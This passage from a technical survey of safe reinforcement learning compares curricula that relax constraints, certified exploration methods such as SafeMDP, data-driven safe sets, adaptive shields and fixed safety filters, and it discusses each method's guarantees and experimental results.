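Two sets of test environments show how much the benefit depends on the task. In *HASARD*, agents trained either for 100 million steps on each of three difficulty levels or for 300 million steps on the hardest level alone. On the hardest level, the staged agents earned a reward of 18.8 in one environment, compared with 6.7 for the directly trained agents, and 15.3 compared with 11.5 in another. Final costs were close to the limit of 5, except that the directly trained agents had a lower cost of 3.9 in the first environment. *HASARD* used these two environments because performance in them fell sharply between levels, which made a curriculum especially likely to help.

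*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with several algorithms in four physics simulations. Starting with easier levels improved performance in a walking task and a humanoid robot task. It also helped all but one algorithm with a robot arm, but did not help in a navigation task. The team also trained agents without a safety constraint and added one halfway through. With the robot arm, all but one algorithm then violated the constraint, which suggests that skills learned without regard to safety can be hard to make safe later.

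### Seeking out danger once the agent is competent

After an agent has mastered the easy settings, it may need extra practice in the dangerous ones. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran look for situations whose safety is uncertain:

1. The agent trains with an ordinary algorithm for 100,000 episodes.
2. The program records 1,000 runs, labels each one safe or unsafe, and uses a neural network to compress the images of each state into a short code.
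3. It draws two boundaries around the safe states, one strict and one generous. States between the boundaries are "tentatively unsafe".
4. The agent trains for another 100,000 episodes, starting from situations that tend to lead to those states.

The program also uses the recorded runs to calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability that the agent breaks a safety constraint. Prashant and Easwaran tested the method with a simulated four-legged robot, Ant, and with CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole:

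| Training | Bounds for Ant | Bounds for CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 episodes | 11–41% | 21–48% |
| Then targeted practice | 9–18% | 10–15% |
| Or more ordinary training | 20–45% | 21–43% |
| Or a curriculum with deliberate disturbances | 9–24% | 10–19% |

Targeted practice gave the narrowest bounds, but an upper bound of 18 percent still allows a violation in nearly one run in five. The figures are averages over several training runs, so they are not guarantees for any single policy. The calculation also assumes that the agent will encounter the same kinds of runs in use as in training. Because the first phase has no protection, the method improves our knowledge of how safe the final policy is but does not prevent harm during learning.

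*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to walking robots. A neural network predicts how severe future safety problems will be in each situation, such as tilting too far or hitting a leg on an obstacle. Once the robot has reached the hardest terrain in simulation, the program gives it more practice where the worst predicted outcomes are most severe.

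On a mix weighted towards difficult terrain, simulated robots trained on tasks ordered by safety failed in 4.8 percent of episodes, compared with 6.2 percent under a curriculum that favors tasks on which the robot is improving. That gap is about as large as the variation between training runs. Tests on real robots gave stronger evidence. Lower-leg collisions were 63 percent less frequent overall, and they were less frequent in each of three matched pairs of training runs.

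SCG avoids tasks that the agent is likely to do unsafely, which suits early training, when an unskilled agent on a real machine needs to avoid danger. This method selects those tasks, which suits later training, when a skilled agent in a simulator can safely practise the rare cases where it fails.

### Changing the task and changing the rule

Moving a hazard or a goal does not change the definition of safety, so the agent has no outdated penalty to unlearn. For the same reason, no sequence of tasks under a fixed prohibition can teach an agent that a forbidden act has become permitted. In the Minecraft grid, a designer could start with maps that have no lava and gradually add it. Under the rule "never touch lava", the agent would learn to go around the lava, but it would still have no reason to cross it after collecting wood and visiting the workbench.

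The designer could write the conditional rule from the start and order the maps instead, beginning with ones where the wood and the workbench are next to the lava. This might help an agent discover the whole sequence. But if permission should depend on the agent's skill, the designer still has to change the rule.

The difficulty levels in benchmarks sometimes mix adding hazards with tightening a rule. In *CRAX*, harder levels for the robot arm increase the number of hazards from 4 to 7 to 10. Harder levels for the humanoid lower the height above which its body incurs a cost, from 1.30 to 1.15 to 1.00 metres. The humanoid's improvement is therefore evidence for tightening a rule in stages, even though the cost limit stays at 25.

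Designers could sometimes change the task instead of loosening the cost limit. In Shperberg and colleagues' first river grid, training under the final limit failed. A designer could start with a river two squares wide and widen it later, so that the agent learns to cross without a higher limit. None of these studies tried this, though Toonen and Simão propose varying the cost limit within a curriculum as future work.

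However, delaying a hazard does not teach the agent about it. An agent that practises driving on empty roads learns to steer and brake but learns nothing about pedestrians, so its first encounters with them are still risky. The delay helps because the agent can already control the car by then. Toonen and Simão likewise attribute the smaller burst of cost in their experiments to agents having learned the basics on easier tasks.

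## Proofs about when an agent may be allowed more

The curricula described so far let an agent do more when its return stabilizes, when it passes a test or when a fixed schedule allows it. None of these events proves that the agent's next step will be safe. Other methods let the agent enter a new region only once data from the permitted region imply, under stated assumptions, that the new one is safe. The constraints then relax because more is known about what is safe, whether or not the agent has become more skilled.

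### Certifying ground before stepping on it

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents an algorithm of this kind called SafeMDP. The agent moves among a finite number of states and knows where each action leads, but not how safe each state is. Each state $s$ has a safety value $r(s)$, of which the agent can take noisy measurements as it moves. This value must be at least a threshold $h$ in every state the agent visits. The designer must supply a few starting states that are certain to be safe.

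SafeMDP estimates $r$ in unvisited states with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which similar states are likely to have similar values. The model gives each state an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. The program then forms a confidence interval:

$$\mu(s) \pm \sqrt{\beta}\;\sigma(s)$$

A larger β makes the interval wider and the agent more cautious. For each state, the program keeps only the overlap of all the intervals so far, so the lower end $l(s)$ never falls.

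The other ingredient is a smoothness assumption. The designer states a maximum rate $L$ at which safety can change with distance $d$. The program certifies a new state $s$ if some state $s'$ that it has already approved satisfies

$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$$

For example, an agent in a corridor might measure a safety margin of 0.6 above the threshold, but with enough uncertainty that it can count on only 0.5. If safety can fall by at most 0.2 per metre, the next 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 metres are certain to be safe, so the agent can certify two more one-metre squares. The guaranteed margin on the second square is only 0.1, which covers half a metre, so the agent needs new data to certify a third. If it walks to the second square and establishes a margin of 0.4 there, it can certify another two metres.

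An agent can get stuck in a safe state. A rover, for example, might drive safely down into a crater and then find the slope too steep to climb. SafeMDP therefore approves a safe state only if the agent can reach it in one step from an approved state and can return to the approved states along a path that is itself certified safe.

The program picks the most uncertain place where a favorable measurement could certify something new, and sends the agent there by the shortest safe path. Exploration ends when the uncertainty at all such places has fallen below a chosen accuracy ε.

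Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state. With the same probability, after a finite number of measurements it has approved every state that any method with accuracy ε could safely reach. The second guarantee is needed because an agent that never moved would satisfy the first.

The proof needs very wide intervals. It sets

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$$

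where $B$ limits how irregular the safety function can be and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ measurements can reveal about it. With δ at 0.05, the second term is about 132,000$\gamma_t$ after 100 measurements. Even if $\gamma_t$ were only 1, the interval would extend 363 standard deviations in each direction. An agent that cautious would hardly move.

### A rover on Mars

The experiment by Turchetta and colleagues used much looser settings. They took real elevation data for a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars and divided it into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety threshold was 25 degrees. It started on flat ground, with a hill it could not climb in one corner and a crater it could not leave in another.

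Within 525 measurements, SafeMDP explored more than 80 percent of the area the rover could safely reach. The alternatives show what each part of the method contributes:

- Without the requirement to be able to return, the rover soon got stuck.
- Without the safety threshold, it crossed the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe move.
- With random exploration, it also attempted an unsafe move.
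- When it measured the most uncertain safe move, whether or not the result could open new ground, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

For this test β was 2, which puts the lower bound 1.4 standard deviations below the estimate. A normally distributed value falls below such a bound about 8 percent of the time, although the five degrees between the threshold and the rover's true limit left some margin. The program also certified squares from the intervals alone and used $L$ only to choose where to measure. The result supports the design of SafeMDP but does not test the guarantee. The researchers had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good exploration, and on the real planet a bad setting could lead to the loss of the rover.

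*Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues) extended the approach from exploring an environment to collecting reward in it.

### The edge of a cliff

SafeMDP's safety guarantee depends on safety changing gradually. Suppose the corridor ends at a cliff one metre ahead, where the margin drops at once from 0.5 to −1. The rule with $L$ at 0.2 still certifies the next 2.5 metres as safe, and the agent walks over the edge. More measurements on the near side would not help, because they would only show that the floor there is solid.

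The designer could allow for the cliff by raising $L$. A fall of 1.5 within one metre requires an $L$ of at least 1.5, and a margin of 0.5 then certifies only the ground within a third of a metre. That is less than one square, so the agent could not take a step even on the flat part of the corridor. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge, and give a discontinuous safety function as their example.

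Measuring a different quantity can sometimes restore smoothness. Distance to the cliff's edge changes gradually even where height does not, so an agent that can sense the edge from afar could use that distance. Lava in the Minecraft grid poses the same problem as the cliff. A solid square can lie directly beside a deadly one, so an agent that senses only the square beneath it has no gradual change to extrapolate from.

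### Growing a safe set, then checking it with new data

SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, April 2026) drops that assumption and allows actions to have random outcomes. The goal is to find a set of states where an agent that starts inside the set can stay there for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The paper assumes that the transition probabilities are weighted sums of features that the designer knows, with weights that the program has to learn.

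1. The program starts with the whole region that the designer counts as safe. Using data from training, it removes every state from which it cannot show a high enough chance of staying inside. Each removal can make other states fail, so it repeats the step until no more drop out. What remains is a tentative set.
2. It collects fresh data, which it uses neither for training the agent nor for building the set.
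3. It repeats the calculation once on the tentative set, using only the fresh data. If every state passes, the set becomes the agent's new safety filter.

The calculation subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated probability. If the estimate for a state's best action is 0.97 and the allowance is 0.03, the result is 0.94, and the state fails when ε is 0.05. With more data, the allowance might shrink to 0.01, and the state would then pass.

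The separate check is necessary because a set chosen for looking safe in one batch of data tends to look safer in that batch than it is. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a set without the required property passes the check with probability at most $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the chosen confidence level.

That figure covers only one check, so if η is 0.95 and the program updates the filter 20 times with independent data, the chance of at least one mistaken approval could be as high as 64 percent. Even after a correct approval, with $N$ at 1 and ε at 0.01, the guarantee for each step permits a 63 percent chance of leaving the set within 100 steps. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the version with repeated updates as a practical template and leave a more precise analysis of its confidence to future work.

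To keep the fresh data independent, the policy that collects them must not depend on the agent's current policy or filter. A fixed policy that stays within the initial safe set would do little harm but would gather little data about the states awaiting approval, while one that goes outside that set could cause the accidents the method is meant to prevent.

An optional rule accepts a new set only if it contains the old one, so that noise in the data does not shrink the filter. The rule would also permanently keep a wrongly approved state in the filter.

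The researchers tested the method on a version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They removed the barriers at the ends of the track so that the car could leave the safe region. For each of two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, the filter raised the number of training runs without violations from 9 of 30 to all 30. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with DQN and fell from 23 to 20 with SARSA. A difference of three runs could be chance, but Hashimoto and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the fall, which is that the car needs momentum to reach the goal and the filter restricts it near the boundary. As in the Mars experiment, they set the width of the confidence bounds with a tuning parameter instead of deriving it from the theorem.

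### A shield that adapts as data arrive

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, August 2026) studies a shield, a filter on the agent's actions, that loosens during ordinary training. The program is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. It counts the transitions that occur, uses the counts to estimate a range for each probability, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the agent then has at least a 95 percent chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest one and any within one percentage point of it.

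When the risk of an accident is known only as a range, the shield's decision depends on which end of the range it uses. Suppose an action has between a 10 and a 30 percent chance of leading to an accident, and the limit is 20 percent. A robust shield uses 30 percent and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10 percent and allows it.

Robust shields can stay too strict because they block untried actions as well as those that have proved dangerous, which prevents the agent from collecting the data that would show an untried action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues address this by letting the agent's random exploratory actions bypass the shield. These are 5 percent of its choices, or about five in a 100-step episode. When they confined exploration to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of five environments.

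Because of the exemption, the shield cannot guarantee safety during training. The default way of computing the ranges also gives no guarantee with a finite amount of data, and an alternative that does needs far more data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for such estimates, a range with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the true value extends 0.22 either side of the estimate after 100 tries and 0.022 after 10,000.

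Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times. In most environments, agents with the adaptive shield had about as many violations during training as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. However, the adaptive shield sometimes greatly reduced reward. In an environment where the agent visits checkpoints around a gravity well, final policies trained without a shield earned a reward of 30.4 but were unsafe in 99 percent of episodes. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the reward was 19.9 and 4.5 percent of episodes were unsafe. With the adaptive shield, 4 percent of episodes were unsafe, but the reward was only 8.3.

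How far ahead the shield looks had a strong effect. Another environment offers two roads of 100 steps, one safe and one that pays more but carries a risk of slipping. Each cell gives the final reward and the share of unsafe episodes:

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Gravity well | Two roads |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.6; 47.1% | 9.6; 40.1% |
| 25 | 22.2; 21.5% | 9.6; 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.6; 6.9% | 9.6; 40.1% |
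| 100 | 8.3; 4.0% | 5.1; 0% |
| 200 | 1.2; 1.5% | 5.1; 0% |

A shield that looks only 75 steps ahead lets the agent take the dangerous road as freely as one that looks six steps ahead.

Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. In an environment where an ant has to get around a predator, updates every 250 episodes led to a reward of −10.7 and 9.7 percent unsafe episodes, while updates every 2,000 episodes led to a reward of 6.1 and 4.0 percent unsafe episodes. In three environments, the first update also temporarily reduced the agent's reward, because the permitted actions changed and the policy had to adapt. A curriculum that changes its protection at every stage is likely to cause similar setbacks.

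Starting cautiously did not always lead to a safer policy. In an aircraft simulation, agents found an imperfect route early, and robust shields then kept them on it because less familiar routes looked riskier. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making it stricter, which is the reverse of their own method and resembles CLiC's falling cost limit. They have not tested this idea.

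### A fixed filter that need not lower the final return

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can train behind one unchanging safety filter and still approach the highest return that any completely safe policy can achieve. This result challenges the case for relaxing a constraint, which assumes that keeping it would limit the agent's performance.

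Their definition of safety is absolute: the probability of ever entering a failure state must be zero. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states from which some policy can guarantee this. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in $\Omega^*$. The theorem has these conditions:

- $\Omega^*$ is not empty, and every training episode starts inside it.
- The filter is *perfect*. It replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone.
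- The environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The learning algorithm converges on ordinary problems of this type, and whatever it needs for that, such as trying actions often enough, still holds behind the filter.
- The same filter stays in place after training.

There are also some technical requirements, such as $\Omega^*$ being closed. The agent itself needs no knowledge of the filter.

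The core of the proof is short. Write $\phi(s,a)$ for the action that the filter carries out when the agent proposes $a$. The best value the agent can obtain behind the filter is a maximum over everything it might propose, and the best value for a safe policy is a maximum over the safe actions only:

$$\max_{a}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)\big]\Big\} = \max_{a \text{ safe}}\Big\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big]\Big\}$$

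The two sides are equal because a perfect filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves each safe action available. For example, if an agent has five actions and one leads into lava, the filter replaces that one with staying put, which is one of the four safe actions. Two proposals now have the same effect, so the maximum over all five equals the maximum over the four safe actions. Since this holds in every state, both problems have the same best return. A policy within some distance of the best behind the filter is therefore within the same distance of the best safe policy.

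Such a filter already prevents every violation, so a stricter early stage cannot prevent any more, nor can it raise the best achievable return. At most, it could help the agent learn faster, which the theorem does not address.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. One task was to reach a goal among four pillars, and the other was to drive fast around a circle inside walls. One of their filters simulates each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a backup policy, and allows the action only if the car can still stop safely. Agents trained with this filter had no violations in five runs of each task. Their final return matched or exceeded that of CPO and of an ordinary algorithm whose episodes ended at the first violation. They also learned faster on the circle task, probably because the filter kept them from wasting time on collisions.

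A second filter used a neural network's estimate of which states are safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either unfiltered method.

These counts exclude any violations before the filter existed. The backup policy and safety estimates came from two million steps of earlier training in a simulator, compared with 100,000 or 150,000 steps for the tasks. The simulation-based filter is also not known to be perfect in the theorem's sense. It blocks some safe actions when the backup policy cannot stop the car in time, so the good returns support the theorem's conclusion but do not directly test it.

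In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the result to games between two robots. If both players use only safe strategies, an equilibrium of the game with perfect filters is also an equilibrium of the original game. They trained simulated four-legged robots to reach the opponent's end of a small field without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. Robots that trained and played with the same learned filter had a higher win rate than robots trained with eight other safe-learning methods, and the approach also worked on a real robot against a human opponent.

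### What is left for a curriculum

The theorem removes one reason for relaxing constraints, but its conditions leave several others.

A filter may be stricter than safety requires. One that enforces "never touch lava" keeps the agent from collecting any reward beyond the lava until the designer loosens the filter to the true requirement. If the designer already knows the bridge rule, the theorem supports enforcing it from the first episode, with the machine state included in the agent's state. Omi and colleagues found that agents trained on the final rule alone did worse than those trained in stages. This is consistent with the theorem because PSL penalizes unsafe actions without blocking them, and their agents trained for a limited time.

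The stronger reason to start strict is that the designer doesn't yet know which states are safe. SafeMDP, robust adaptive shields, and Hashimoto and colleagues' method all start with a filter that is too strict because they lack data, and loosen it as data arrive. In these cases, relaxing the filter brings it closer to the perfect one that the theorem assumes.

The theorem does not apply when absolute safety is impossible. On an open map of the Minecraft grid, for example, random slips can always carry the agent into lava, so $\Omega^*$ is empty.

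In other tasks the designer deliberately allows some cost. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 0.5 on average cost. The best policy within the limit takes a costly action half the time and earns an average reward of 0.5. A filter that bans the action rules out this policy. The theorem therefore does not settle whether limits should rise, as in Simmer, or fall, as in CLiC, since both methods allow a positive average cost.

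*PROSH* also presents a filter for average costs, which gives the agent a risk budget to divide among its actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the filter preserves the best return when every action has a predictable outcome, but their proof does not cover random outcomes. Their limit on cost during training depends on how accurately the program has learned to predict costs.

Often no adequate filter is available. Oh and colleagues note that exact methods for computing one are impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions, and the car's observations have at least 40. Shields for problems with a finite number of states need a model of whatever affects safety. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) automated most of the other steps in a software library, and they describe specifying this model as the remaining requirement. A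 designer without a model must use something cruder, such as a cost limit or a narrow region known to be safe, and can reasonably loosen it later.

The condition that the filter stays in place after training matters most for machines that train in a laboratory. Suppose the best action for the agent beside the lava is to stay put. If it proposes stepping into the lava, the filter makes it stay put anyway, so the agent has no reason to prefer one proposal over the other. If it happens to learn to propose the step, it will behave perfectly while the filter is in place but walk into the lava once someone removes it.

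An agent that will lose its protection therefore has to learn to do without it. CISR teaches this by limiting rescues, and SAILR by penalizing each override. Either approach could be combined with a filter that gradually intervenes less, but the filtering theorem guarantees nothing about what happens once the filter is gone.

The theorem leaves open how fast agents learn, because it describes what an agent approaches with unlimited training, and real agents stop well before that. In the first river grid of Shperberg and colleagues, agents found the permitted crossing only with a falling limit, which led them to take extra steps in the water. A perfect filter that counted those steps might get agents across without ever exceeding the final limit, by letting them wade only while they could still reach a bank in time. Neither Oh and colleagues nor Shperberg and colleagues compared such a filter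 with a falling limit.
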